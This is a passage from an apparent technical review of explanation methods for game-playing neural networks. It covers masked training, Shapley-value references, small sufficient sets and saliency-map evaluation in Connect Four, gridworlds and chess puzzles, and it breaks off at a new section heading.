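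Policies trained this way become overconfident in other games with hidden information too. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, used PPO to train a network on a four-player card game in which players can't see each other's hands. Without an entropy bonus, the network often gave one play a probability above 90%, even at the start of the game, when it had almost no information about the other hands.

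### A larger entropy bonus

The simplest fix is to raise the entropy weight. In Patwa's Big 2 experiments, a weight of 0.05 raised the win rate against three copies of a rule-based player from 37.1% to 43.5%, and a weight of 0.10 gave 39.7%. An equally strong player would win 25%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the weights do not carry over to Connect Four because one win in Big 2 can be worth up to 39 points. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) also note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that a related method that does well in such games uses more entropy than is usual in single-player problems.

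A larger entropy bonus would spread the policy more evenly across moves when none stands out, but it would not turn the policy into an average over hidden possibilities. With an entropy weight β, the ideal policy for a single decision is proportional to exp(Q(m)/β). In the example with two columns, β = 0.01 still gives column 6 a probability of almost exactly 1, and lowering that to 0.6 would require a β of about 1. With that weight, the player would choose a certain win over a certain loss only 88% of the time, so no single weight gives the right probabilities on both boards.

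### Q-learning and "I don't know"

Wäldchen and colleagues propose two other remedies but did not test them. The first is Q-learning, in which the network estimates a value Q(m) for each move and plays the move with the highest. Training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next move. With a squared-error loss, the best estimate is the average value over all boards consistent with the visible colours. If those colours give no useful information, the network should therefore assign every move about the same middling value. When all moves are equally good, many policies are optimal, but there is still only one correct set of estimates.

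Q-learning addresses the cause of the failure but produces a weaker player. In Patwa's comparison, it won 27.3% of games against the rule-based players, ten percentage points less than PPO without an entropy bonus. Rudolph and colleagues point out that some value-based methods can't randomize their moves at all, which is disastrous in a game like rock-paper-scissors. Predictability should matter less in a Connect Four test, because the opponent doesn't adapt to the player's habits. A more serious concern is that each Q-learning estimate depends on other estimates, and errors can build up when the network sees only part of each board. We still need to measure whether Q-learning gives good averages on heavily masked boards.

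The existing network's value output may be a partial solution, since it also estimates an average result. In their talk, Wäldchen and colleagues suggest using it instead of the policy. Because the value output rates the position as a whole, it can help show why red is winning, but it is less useful for showing why red played column 6 rather than column 2.

Their second proposal, for supervised learning, is to allow an "I don't know" answer that scores better than a wrong one. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. It is then best to answer only if the probability of being right is above 0.5. This removes the arbitrary answers on nearly empty boards. However, a network that maximises this score would jump from abstaining to full confidence at the threshold, so whichever colour pushed the probability past 0.5 would get all the credit, and colours that raised it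 from 0.1 to 0.4 would get none. In play, the designer would also have to decide what happens when the network abstains, since Connect Four does not allow passing.

### Training a second network

Because Connect Four has a solver, one could drop the rewards and train a network with log loss to predict the solver's moves from partly hidden boards. The network would have a well-defined target however many colours were hidden. One could also keep a strong player such as FI and train a second network, often called a surrogate, to imitate it on partial inputs, as Frye and colleagues do. Covert and colleagues make a surrogate by fine-tuning a copy of an image classifier. They prove that the best possible surrogate gives the original model's average output over all inputs that match the visible part.

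*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) applies the idea to policies. A second network is trained to predict the first network's move probabilities from randomly masked states. The loss is squared error, so the second network again learns the average. Beechey and Şimşek tested this on Mastermind, in which the player guesses a secret code and gets clues after each guess. In a version with eight features and 53 states, they could compute the correct averages exactly, and the network's mean squared error fell below 0.01. In the largest version, with 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, training still converged after about 1.2 million updates. They could not compute exact averages for that version, so convergence shows only that the training was stable.

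Averaging the original policy remains the usual choice, for example in *ReShap* (2026), a method for explaining policies with many features and actions.

A good surrogate would fix PI-100's problem but play worse. In the example with two columns, suppose FI always finds the winning move when it sees the whole board. The surrogate then plays column 6 with probability 0.6 and column 2 with probability 0.4, for an average result of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. A player that always chooses column 6 averages 0.2. The policy that wins the most games with hidden colours therefore differs from the one that best measures how much those colours matter. Using PI-50 for both purposes, as Wäldchen and colleagues do, is a compromise that gets worse as more colours are hidden.

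### Counterfactual Training for text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) had already applied masked training, which they call Counterfactual Training, to text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words.

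They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and a method explains its output by replacing the word with a special mask symbol. That symbol never appeared in training, so the classifier's response depends on accidents such as the initial weights, and the explanation partly reflects the random seed. PI-100 shows that the seed can also matter on inputs that do occur in training, if the objective doesn't determine what the output should be. This is less of a problem for Counterfactual Training, because a classifier trained with log loss has a definite target even when only one word in twenty remains.

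The method lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. On a dataset of sentence pairs, it improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly removed the large differences that ordinary classifiers showed between ways of hiding a word, such as replacing it with a mask symbol or deleting it. For ordinary classifiers, filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best alternative, so realistic filling does not guarantee sensible outputs.

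PI-50 lost much more strength than these classifiers lost accuracy. This may be partly because Hase and colleagues keep a complete copy of every text, so half of the training inputs are unmasked. On a Connect Four board with 40 pieces, PI-50 receives all the colours only 5% of the time. Adding complete boards to each batch would be an easy test of this explanation. The tasks also differ, since a few words often reveal a review's sentiment, while one hidden colour in Connect Four can conceal a win.

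Explanations of the retrained classifiers often scored worse. A common measure is how far the classifier's confidence falls when the words an explanation marks as important are removed. For explanations found by random search, this drop was smaller on every dataset after Counterfactual Training, by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary classifiers' behaviour on strange inputs, where it is easier to find words whose removal pushes the confidence to an extreme, so the ordinary classifiers' higher scores were partly an artefact. A separate evaluation network trained on masked inputs, as in EVAL-X, would avoid the strange inputs but might not behave like the classifier people want to explain.

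Hase and colleagues do not claim that masked training removes all influence of the random seed. They trained ten classifiers per dataset with different seeds to see how much the results varied. Wäldchen and colleagues appear to have used one network of each type. Training several copies of PI-50 with different seeds and comparing their moves on the same partly hidden boards would show how much of its behaviour comes from the seed rather than the game.

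## Computing reference attributions from the trained player

Because PI-50 trained on partly hidden boards, its output can serve directly as the characteristic function v(S). Wäldchen and colleagues use v(S) to calculate Shapley values and small sufficient sets, which follow from definitions of importance rather than from a rule for passing signals back through the network. Both can serve as references for faster saliency methods, as long as the player's output on partial boards is sensible.

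### Two versions of v(S)

Take a board with t pieces, and let S be the set of pieces whose colours the player can see. Let a* be the move the player considers most probable when it sees all t colours. The policy and value outputs give two characteristic functions:

v_pol(S) = the probability of a* when the player sees only the colours in S

v_val(S) = the value output when the player sees only the colours in S

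The first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between −1 and 1. The move a* stays fixed no matter how few colours are visible. In the position from the first section, v_pol(S) is always the probability of column 6, even if the player would choose column 4 on a nearly blank board. Without this rule, a high v_pol might only mean that the player was sure of some move.

The two functions can give the same piece scores of opposite sign. Suppose red can win in column 2 or column 6, and the player assigns column 6 the higher probability. Revealing the pieces that make column 2 a win may lower the probability of column 6, which would give those pieces negative scores under v_pol. They probably get positive scores under v_val, because a second way to win is good for red. Wäldchen and colleagues base their reference values on v_pol.

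### The Shapley formula and its axioms

The Shapley value of piece i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (t − |S| − 1)! / t!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. The factor in square brackets is the probability that, in a random order of all t pieces, exactly the pieces in S come before i.

In the invented three-colour example from the first section, v is 0.15, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.95 with zero, one, two and three colours visible. A colour therefore adds 0.05 if it comes first, 0.20 if it comes second and 0.55 if it comes last. Each position is equally likely, so each colour's Shapley value is (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.55)/3, the 0.27 given earlier.

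The introduction to the Connect Four paper omits a factor of 1/t from the formula. Omitting it would give each colour 0.80, three times too much. The mistake would not change the ranking of the pieces, and the formula Wäldchen and colleagues later use for sampling is correct.

Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between v with all colours visible and v with none.
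- Symmetry: two pieces get the same score if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two characteristic functions, each score is the same weighted sum of the scores for those functions.
- Null player: a piece that never changes v gets zero.

In Beechey and colleagues' example, two parties in a parliament have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties together have a majority, so each party has a Shapley value of 1/3 despite the difference in size. They also write, mistakenly, that the null player axiom follows from the other three. Without it, a map could divide the total equally among all pieces, which satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity on any board but gives useless pieces a share.

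### Estimating the values from random orders

An exact calculation needs v for all 2^t sets of pieces, and nobody knows an efficient way to avoid this for characteristic functions in general. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore estimate each value by sampling:

1. Put the t pieces in a random order.
2. Show the player only the colours that come before piece i, and record v.
3. Show the colour of piece i as well, and record how much v changes.
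4. Repeat with new random orders and average the changes.

Revealing the colours of the t pieces one at a time, in a single order, takes t + 1 runs of the network and gives one change in its output for each piece.

The number of orders needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from the true mean. If all samples lie in a range of width R, the average of N samples satisfies

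P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²/R²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable risk of a larger error, and solving for N gives

N = R² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Wäldchen and colleagues choose an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 99%, so ε and δ are both 0.01. With R = 1, N is 5.298/0.0002, or about 26,500, which is the number they report.

R = 1 is too small. The probability v_pol lies between 0 and 1, but revealing a colour can raise or lower it, so the change can lie between −1 and 1. With R = 2, the same guarantee takes about 106,000 orders, and 26,500 orders guarantee only an error below 0.02. Changes in v_val can run from −2 to 2, which raises the number to about 424,000. The guarantee also applies to each piece separately. To be 99% sure that all the scores on a 20-piece board are within 0.01, the bound for v_pol requires about 166,000 orders.

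In practice 26,500 orders are probably plenty, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case. If the changes for a piece have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 0.0012.

Many boards don't need sampling. The eight-piece position has 256 sets of colours, which a network can process almost at once. With 19 pieces there are 524,288 sets, slightly fewer than the 530,000 network runs needed for 26,500 random orders. Sampling takes far fewer runs on fuller boards, about 1.1 million instead of 1.1 trillion with 40 pieces. Wäldchen and colleagues mention two sampling schemes that are more efficient, but decided that the extra computation they require was not worthwhile for such a small input.

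### Leaving out the emptiest boards

Full Shapley values include boards on which the player sees almost no colours. PI-50 did not train on these, and PI-100's policy is arbitrary on many of them. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore define partial Shapley values, which count a piece's contribution only when enough colours are already visible. If h is the largest share of colours that may be hidden, the partial value is

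φ_i(h) = (1/t!) · Σ (v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P))

Here P is the set of pieces that come before i, and the sum runs over the orders in which P contains at least (1 − h)t pieces.

The Connect Four paper defines p_h inconsistently. The formula requires at least p_h·t pieces before i, which makes p_h the share already revealed. The accompanying text calls p_h the hidden percentage and says that piece i must be among the last p_h·t pieces. The two definitions agree only at p_h = 0.5. The hidden share must be the intended meaning, because the paper reports results for p_h = 1, where the formula would require all t pieces, including i itself, to come before i.

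An idealised board with 20 pieces shows what the restriction does. Suppose the player chooses a* with certainty if it sees three particular colours and never chooses it otherwise. A deciding piece then adds 1 if the other two come before it and 0 if they do not. When m pieces come before it, the probability that they include the other two is m(m − 1)/(19 · 18). Each m from 0 to 19 is equally likely, so the full Shapley value is

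(1/20) · Σ m(m − 1)/342 = 2280/6840 = 1/3

For the partial value at 50%, the sum starts at m = 10 and gives 2040/6840, or about 0.298. The three values add up to 0.895 instead of 1. The missing 0.105 is the probability that all three deciding pieces are among the first ten, in which case the player can already determine the move before the sum includes any contributions.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that partial values keep symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom but not efficiency. In any one order, the contributions that count add up to v with all colours visible minus v at the point where counting starts. At 50% on a board with an even number of pieces, the partial values therefore add up to v with all colours visible minus the average v with a random half visible.

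A program that samples only the permitted orders and averages the results divides by half as many orders as the formula does, so each deciding piece in the example gets 0.596, though the ranking stays the same. The cut-off at 50% also goes slightly beyond PI-50's training. On a 20-piece board, the calculation uses boards with ten hidden colours, but PI-50 practically never trained with more than nine. This mismatch occurs whenever red is to move, because the number of pieces is then even. Requiring one more visible colour would avoid it.

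Beechey and colleagues criticise the restriction because some features matter only when many others are missing. Suppose the player can find the move from any one of four colours, out of 20. The full Shapley value of each of the four is 0.25. A random half of the 20 colours includes at least one of the four about 96% of the time, so their partial values are only 0.011 each, and small errors in v could easily hide them. The criticism matters less for a single winning line, where the player needs all three colours and the partial values keep 89% of the total. It would matter more for a player that relies on redundant cues.

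### A move that wins twice

Shapley values divide the credit among all the reasons for a move, while a small sufficient set gives one reason that is enough. In a talk on their study, Wäldchen and colleagues define this set as the smallest set S for which v(S) equals v for the full board.

The difference shows up when a move completes two lines. In this position, red is to move. Players can reach it by playing columns 4, 3, 4, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 1, 6, 4 and 7, with red starting.

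```
row 6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 4   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 3   .  .  R  R  .  .  .
row 2   .  R  B  R  .  .  .
row 1   R  B  B  R  B  B  B
col     1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

A red piece in column 4 lands in row 4. It completes a vertical line with the three pieces below it and a diagonal with the red pieces in columns 1, 2 and 3. Suppose v is 1 if the player sees the colours of all three existing pieces in either line, and 0 otherwise.

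| Reference | Each piece in the vertical line | Each piece in the diagonal | Each blue piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Shapley value | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Partial Shapley value at 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0 |
| Small sufficient set, one solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Small sufficient set, other solution | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley values correctly show that both lines matter, but not that the pieces work in groups of three. The values would be the same if any one of the six colours were enough. A small sufficient set does identify a group, but it leaves out the other line. Since the definition gives no reason to prefer one line over the other, an evaluator who uses such a set as the reference would have to accept either.

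### Searching for a small sufficient set

A real network rarely gives exactly the same probability on a partial board as on the full one. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore fix a maximum size k and look for the set that comes closest:

minimise (v(all) − v(S))² over all sets S with at most k pieces

In the three-colour example, the best set with one colour has an error of 0.75² = 0.56, the best with two has an error of 0.55² = 0.30, and the set of all three has an error of 0.

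Even approximate solutions are hard to find for neural networks in general, so the search uses a continuous mask, as Macdonald and colleagues did for photographs. The mask assigns each piece a number m. The program multiplies the piece's entry in the red or blue grid by m, leaves the grid of open squares unchanged, and measures the squared change in the probability of a*. Hidden colours therefore become zeros instead of random noise.

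The Frank-Wolfe algorithm then improves the mask in small steps. At each step, it computes how a slight increase in each m would change the error, and picks the k pieces for which the increase would reduce the error most. It then moves the current mask part of the way towards a mask with 1 for those pieces and 0 for the rest. The new mask lies between two permitted masks, so its total stays within the limit. Wäldchen and colleagues take 50 steps and use the final mask as the saliency map.

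If different steps select different pieces, the final mask contains fractions, which take the search off the manifold. PI-50 was trained on entries of 1 for red pieces and 0 for hidden pieces, but never 0.5. On the board with two winning lines and k = 3, the mask could converge to 0.5 for all six red pieces. The network might then give column 4 a high probability, which would make the error almost zero. But a real set can contain only three pieces, and only two of the 20 ways to choose three of the six complete a line.

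Wäldchen and colleagues saw signs of this problem. With the continuous mask, the network almost always ranked the right move first. When they kept only the k pieces with the highest mask values and hid the rest completely, it sometimes ranked another move first. With a large k, many pieces had the maximum value of 1, so they had to break ties at random.

For small k, a program could avoid fractions by trying every set. A 40-piece board has only 10,701 sets of up to three pieces, fewer than the random orders used for Shapley values. But the search would still be off the manifold for PI-50, because showing three of 40 colours hides far more than PI-50 saw hidden in training. Staying within its training range means showing at least 21 colours. There are about 131 billion sets of exactly that size, and most of the pieces in a good set would be there only to reach 21. Since PI-100 is unreliable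 on nearly blank boards, a useful search for small sets would need a player with a better training objective.

### Averaging over the states an agent visits

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, calculate reference values without retraining the player. Their framework, SVERL, averages the original player's output over all the states that match the visible features. It weights each state by its conditional probability given those features, based on how often the player is in each state when it follows its own policy (the occupancy distribution). These probabilities are like those described earlier for partly hidden Connect Four boards, but in a small game a program can list every state. Beechey and colleagues estimate the occupancy distribution by letting the player act in its environment, then calculate the Shapley values using every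 set of features.

One of their examples is a grid two squares wide and three squares high. The agent starts in one of the two bottom squares and has to reach the top row. Every move subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the top adds 10, so the best possible return is 8 from a bottom square and 9 from a middle square. The best move is always north. The features are the coordinates x and y, and the agent spends equal time in each of the four squares below the top row. The table shows the average predicted return for an agent at the bottom left.

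| Visible coordinates | Returns in the matching squares | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8.5 |
| x | 8, 9 | 8.5 |
| y | 8, 8 | 8 |
| x and y | 8 | 8 |

Revealing y lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether or not x is already visible. The Shapley value of y is therefore −0.5, and that of x is 0. The −0.5 measures how y changes an observer's estimate of the return. It doesn't mean that knowing y harms the agent, which goes north in every square and so earns 8 from the bottom left whatever it can see.

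### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey and colleagues therefore use a different characteristic function for each thing one might want to explain:

- Behaviour: the average probability of the chosen action over the states that match the visible features.
- Prediction: the average estimated return over those states.
- Outcome: the return the agent would really get if it acted on the visible features in the current state and on all features everywhere else.

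To attribute outcomes, the agent samples its action in the current state from the behaviour function's averaged probabilities. A missing feature therefore affects the return only by changing what the agent does.

The road-sign example gives three different answers at the first of the car's two junctions. The car turns right there, but the route to the left is equally long. The car visits both junctions equally often, and the second is closer to the goal. As before, either part of a sign is enough to tell the junctions apart.

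| What v measures at the first junction | Both parts visible | Arrow only | Distance only | Neither | Shapley value of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of turning right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (actual return) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |

The sign makes the car turn right and has no effect on how well the car does. It lowers the estimated return because it shows that the goal is still far away.

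A tic-tac-toe example shows more clearly how attributions for a value function can mislead. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw. In the position they discuss, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent has to block the third square. Shapley values computed for the agent's value function are zero on all nine squares, because the predicted result is a draw whatever the agent can see. Shapley values computed for outcomes are highest on the opponent's two marks, because an agent that cannot see these marks may fail to block and so lose.

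In these terms, v_pol measures behaviour and v_val measures prediction. A map based on v_val could therefore miss the pieces that force a block in Connect Four, if the value output hardly changes when they appear. Neither function measures outcomes, which would require having the player choose a move from the partial board and then playing out the rest of the game.

Outcome values can be negative even when the information is true. In another gridworld, the agent starts at the bottom left or the bottom right and always reaches the goal through the right-hand column. At the bottom right, an agent that sees neither coordinate goes north with probability 6/7, since north is the best move in most of the squares it visits. If it sees only that it is in the bottom row, it might be at the bottom left, where it should go east, so the probability of north falls to 2/3 and the expected return falls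 from 6.83 to 6.5. The y-coordinate has an outcome value of about −0.17. Its value for the probability of going north is also negative, so the sampling bound has to allow for contributions below zero.

### How far exact calculation goes

The largest game in which Beechey and colleagues use every set of features is 4×4 Minesweeper with two mines, which has about 175,000 states. In the position they examine, several numbers reveal where one mine is, but only the number in column 4, row 2 locates the other. That square gets the highest value for both behaviour and outcome.

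One move later, the two unopened squares that hide mines have negative outcome values. Beechey and colleagues suspected that an agent is more likely to open a square if it can see that the square is still closed. The behaviour values they calculated for opening each square were positive, as expected. But they were also positive one move earlier, when one of the mined squares did not have a negative outcome value. In that position, seeing that the square was closed raised the probability of the best move more than it raised the probability of hitting the mine.

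The follow-up check was worthwhile because it is easy to invent a reason for a score. The 2023 paper also explained why the y-coordinate of a taxi that has to collect a passenger mattered more to its performance than the x-coordinate. In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues report that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. The explanation had sounded reasonable because it considered only some of the combinations of features that go into a Shapley value.

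According to Beechey and Şimşek, the number of terms in an exact explanation's computation is the number of feature sets times the number of states. The Minesweeper board requires 2¹⁶ × 175,000, or about 11 billion terms. Connect Four with one feature per square would require about 2 × 10²⁵.

Using colour features greatly reduces the computation on small boards. If the occupied squares are known, an eight-piece board has at most 8!/(4! 4!) = 70 possible colourings. A program could run FI on each of them and average the results, using weights determined by FI's own move probabilities. This would give reference values for a player that always sees the whole board, without training a weaker player. They would differ from PI-50's values, partly because an exact average treats a single hidden colour as known. The number of colourings also grows quickly, to as many as 184,756 with 20 pieces.

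On larger problems, a network can learn to estimate the Shapley values. Among all scores with the correct total, Shapley values give the best least-squares fit between the summed scores of each set of features and v for that set minus v for no features, with more weight on individual sets that are very small or nearly complete. Beechey and Şimşek train a network on this objective to output the scores of all features at once, so a new state needs one pass through the network instead of thousands of samples.

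In Beechey and Şimşek's small version of Mastermind, the estimated outcome values were close to the exact ones, but when v came from a trained network, errors in v carried over into the scores. For behaviour values, they avoided this by training on the original policy's output for one random matching state at a time. This halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values of v.

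In the largest version of Mastermind, the network that estimates the scores also converged. In one position that Beechey and Şimşek examined, it gave scores of roughly zero to the empty rows of the board, which the best policy does not need. This agrees with the null player axiom, but it is a weak test, since a network could score the empty rows correctly and still rank the others wrongly.

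## Scoring saliency maps against the pieces that decide a move

The reference values in the previous section come from the player's own output, so they describe model truth. For a winning move, Connect Four also has a task truth, which is the set of deciding pieces that form a line of four with the move. A saliency map for the move should rank these pieces highest if the player chose the move because of the line.

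### Counting the top three pieces

Wäldchen and colleagues ran their player against itself and kept 500 final positions in which it gave the winning move a probability of at least 90%. For each saliency method, they took the three highest-scoring pieces on each board and counted how many were deciding pieces, so a method can get from zero to three hits per board.

These counts mean little without knowing how well a random ranking would do. If a board has t pieces, of which d are deciding pieces, the probability of exactly j hits is

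C(d, j) · C(t − d, 3 − j) / C(t, 3)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n. With 20 pieces and a single line, there are 1,140 ways to choose three pieces. Of these, 680 include no deciding piece, 408 include one, 51 include two and only one includes all three. The table compares this with some other cases.

| Board and ranking | No hits | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
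| 20 pieces, one line, random ranking | 59.6% | 35.8% | 4.5% | 0.09% |
| 6 pieces, one line, random ranking | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% |
| 20 pieces, two lines (six deciding pieces), random ranking | 31.9% | 47.9% | 18.4% | 1.8% |
| 20 pieces, one line, winner's pieces first in random order | 29.2% | 52.5% | 17.5% | 0.8% |

Chance matters most in short games. The shortest possible game ends on the seventh move, with six pieces already on the board, and a random map then gets at least two hits half of the time. A random map is also easy to beat, because the deciding pieces always belong to the player who is about to win. On 20-piece boards, a map that chose at random from that player's pieces would get at least two hits 18% of the time, compared with 4.6% for a random map. Wäldchen and colleagues include a random map in their comparison but no baseline that uses colour.

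If the winning move completes several lines, a piece from any of them counts as a hit. This makes hits easier to get. A map can also get three hits by picking two pieces from one line and one from another, although those three pieces are not a complete reason for the move.

### Shapley values lose to faster methods

Partial Shapley values got at least two hits on at least 75% of the boards, well above chance even for the shortest games. They did best with PI-50 as the player and a hidden share of 50%. Including nearly blank boards made the results worse for both PI-50 and PI-100. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that 50% works best because it uses the largest range of partial boards that still resemble those PI-50 was trained on, and because PI-50 plays better than PI-100.

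The Frank-Wolfe search for small sufficient sets was faster but found fewer deciding pieces. With a large size limit k, random tie-breaking gave average results. With a small k, the search more often found either all three deciding pieces or none. In many of the bad cases, it picked pieces that indicated the right move for a different reason.

A six-piece board shows how this can happen. Red is to move after columns 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 and 7.

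```
row 1   R  R  R  .  B  B  B
col     1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

Column 4 wins for red and blocks blue. Suppose the player always chooses column 4 if it sees the colours of all three red pieces or all three blue pieces, and never chooses it otherwise. A search for the best three-piece set can then return either the red row or the blue row, since both preserve the move perfectly. The red row scores three hits and the blue row scores none. Each of the six pieces has a Shapley value of 1/6, so a map based on Shapley values ranks them equally, and breaking the tie to pick three will usually give one or two hits.

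Surprisingly, the faster methods (DeepSHAP, gradient maps, LRP-ε and Guided Backpropagation) all found far more deciding pieces than Shapley sampling, though Shapley values are the ones with a theoretical justification. In their talk, Wäldchen and colleagues attribute this to the policy's unstable output when many colours are hidden. That would explain poor results for full Shapley values, but it is less convincing for partial values at 50%, which leave out nearly all of the boards where the output is unstable.

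Sampling error probably doesn't explain the misses either. With 26,500 random orders, an estimate is very probably within 0.02 of the true value, while a deciding piece on the previous section's idealised 20-piece board has a partial value of about 0.3. When Shapley values miss a deciding piece, the usual reason must be that PI-50's output on partial boards depended more on other pieces.

The methods may measure different things. A gradient map describes how the network responds near the full board, where the whole line is visible. Shapley values average over boards with some colours missing. If a random ten of the 20 colours are visible, the player sees all three deciding pieces only 10.5% of the time. Otherwise it has to choose a move from weaker evidence, and Shapley values give credit to that evidence. A test against the completed line therefore favours methods that explain the full board,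 and a better score on it does not show that a gradient map is a better guide to which colours PI-50 needs to see.

### Does the player rely on the line?

Wäldchen and colleagues treat the deciding pieces as the ground truth because the policy finds a winning move in 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the policy responds to lines of three in some way. The board has 69 possible winning lines, and a policy that ignored them would usually pick the wrong column. A misleading cue, such as the blue row in the earlier example of a network trained against one opponent, could explain the success rate only if it accompanied nearly every win.

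But the 99% success rate covers only positions in which a win exists. A network that needed just two of its own pieces in a line with an open square to predict a win would often predict wins that are not there. It could still find nearly all the real ones, as long as it gave a column with three pieces in line an even higher probability. We therefore can't conclude from the success rate that all three pieces matter equally.

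Restricting the test to confident wins is sensible, because even strong networks miss wins. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) describes a position where White can checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen. Leela Chess Zero, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead, gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a different capture 35.8%. The pieces involved in the checkmate would be a poor reference for explaining why the network ranked the other capture higher.

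The 90% threshold also excludes some positions from the Connect Four test. If two different columns win, a player that splits its probability between them won't reach 90% on either, so the test drops the board. Boards on which one move completes two lines stay in.

PI-50 plays better than random even when every colour is hidden, so it also uses information other than colour. Suppose it gives the winning column of a final board a probability of 0.4 with every colour hidden and 0.95 with every colour visible. The full Shapley values of the colours then add up to 0.55. No map of colour features can show where the other 0.4 came from, and the deciding-pieces test does not penalise this omission.

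A more direct check would be to break the line and test whether PI-50 still prefers the column. A program could swap the colours of a deciding piece and an opposing piece elsewhere, which keeps the counts balanced. It would then have to discard boards that no game can produce and boards on which the column is still a good move for another reason. If PI-50 still strongly prefers the column on the remaining boards, the line was not the reason for its choice. With the solver and the list of reachable positions, this test takes little computation in Connect Four, and it would show on which of the 500 boards the deciding pieces are a fair reference.

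### Asking chess experts

Most good chess moves do not complete anything as simple as a line of four, so researchers have asked people which pieces matter. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) did this in *Explain Your Move* to test SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which did well in some of the Atari tests described earlier.

SARFA removes one piece at a time and compares the engine's estimated values of the possible moves before and after. It first turns the values into probabilities with a softmax. Let Δp be the fall in the probability of the chosen move when the piece disappears. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of the other moves before and after, which is zero if their relative probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. The score of the piece is

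S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1/(1 + D)

A piece's score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low. Suppose removing a knight lowers the probability of the chosen move from 0.8 to 0.3, so that Δp is 0.5. The knight scores 0.62 if the other moves hardly change relative to each other (D = 0.25), and 0.33 if they change a lot (D = 3). Removing a queen that plays no part in the idea behind the move may make every move worse by the same amount, in which case Δp and the queen's score are both zero.

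Puri and colleagues compared SARFA with two older methods. Greydanus and colleagues score a piece by how much removing it changes the whole policy or the value of the position, while Iyer and colleagues score it by how much removing it changes the value of the chosen move. In a position where Stockfish traps a rook and a queen with a bishop move, both older methods also highlighted White's own queen, which has nothing to do with the trap.

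For a larger test, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts with Elo ratings above 2200 marked the pieces important to that move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, higher than the older methods. This area is the probability that a piece the experts marked gets a higher score than one they did not mark, so a random map would get 0.5.

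This measure is more lenient than counting the correct pieces among the top three. On a board with 20 pieces, a map that ranked the three correct ones first, second and fourth would have an area of 0.98, but only two hits out of three.

Removing a random piece that the experts had left unmarked did not change SARFA's result of 0.92. But the experts described what a person needs to notice to find the move. Stockfish 10, the engine in this test, searches through continuations and judges the resulting positions with heuristics, so it may reach the same move through lines that no expert would mention. Agreement with the experts is therefore evidence that a map is plausible, but only indirect evidence that it is faithful to the engine.

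Puri and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people. Forty players rated 1600 to 2000 each got fifteen puzzles, some without a map and some with a map from one of the three methods.

| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

In the paper's table, players with the maps of Iyer and colleagues solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map, and took longer. The text nevertheless describes these maps as marginally better than no map. The introduction's claims of nearly 25% better accuracy and 31% less time than existing approaches do not match the table either.

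If the 600 answers were spread evenly over the four conditions, SARFA's lead of 16 points over no map would be almost three standard errors, so it is probably real. The other maps hurt players' results by an even larger margin. Puri and colleagues noticed that the maps of Greydanus and colleagues often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. A saliency map in this study is essentially a hint, and it can help players find the solution without describing how the engine found it.

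Like other methods that remove pieces, SARFA cannot score the kings or show that an empty square or an open file was important. It removes one piece at a time, so it can also miss two pieces that do the same job. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* adapts LIME to score kings too, by moving a piece to another square instead of removing it. On 102 puzzles, this method did about as well as the best existing ones. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) objects to removing or moving pieces, because changing even one piece usually changes the nature of a chess position, even if the board looks similar.

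### The discs that make a move legal

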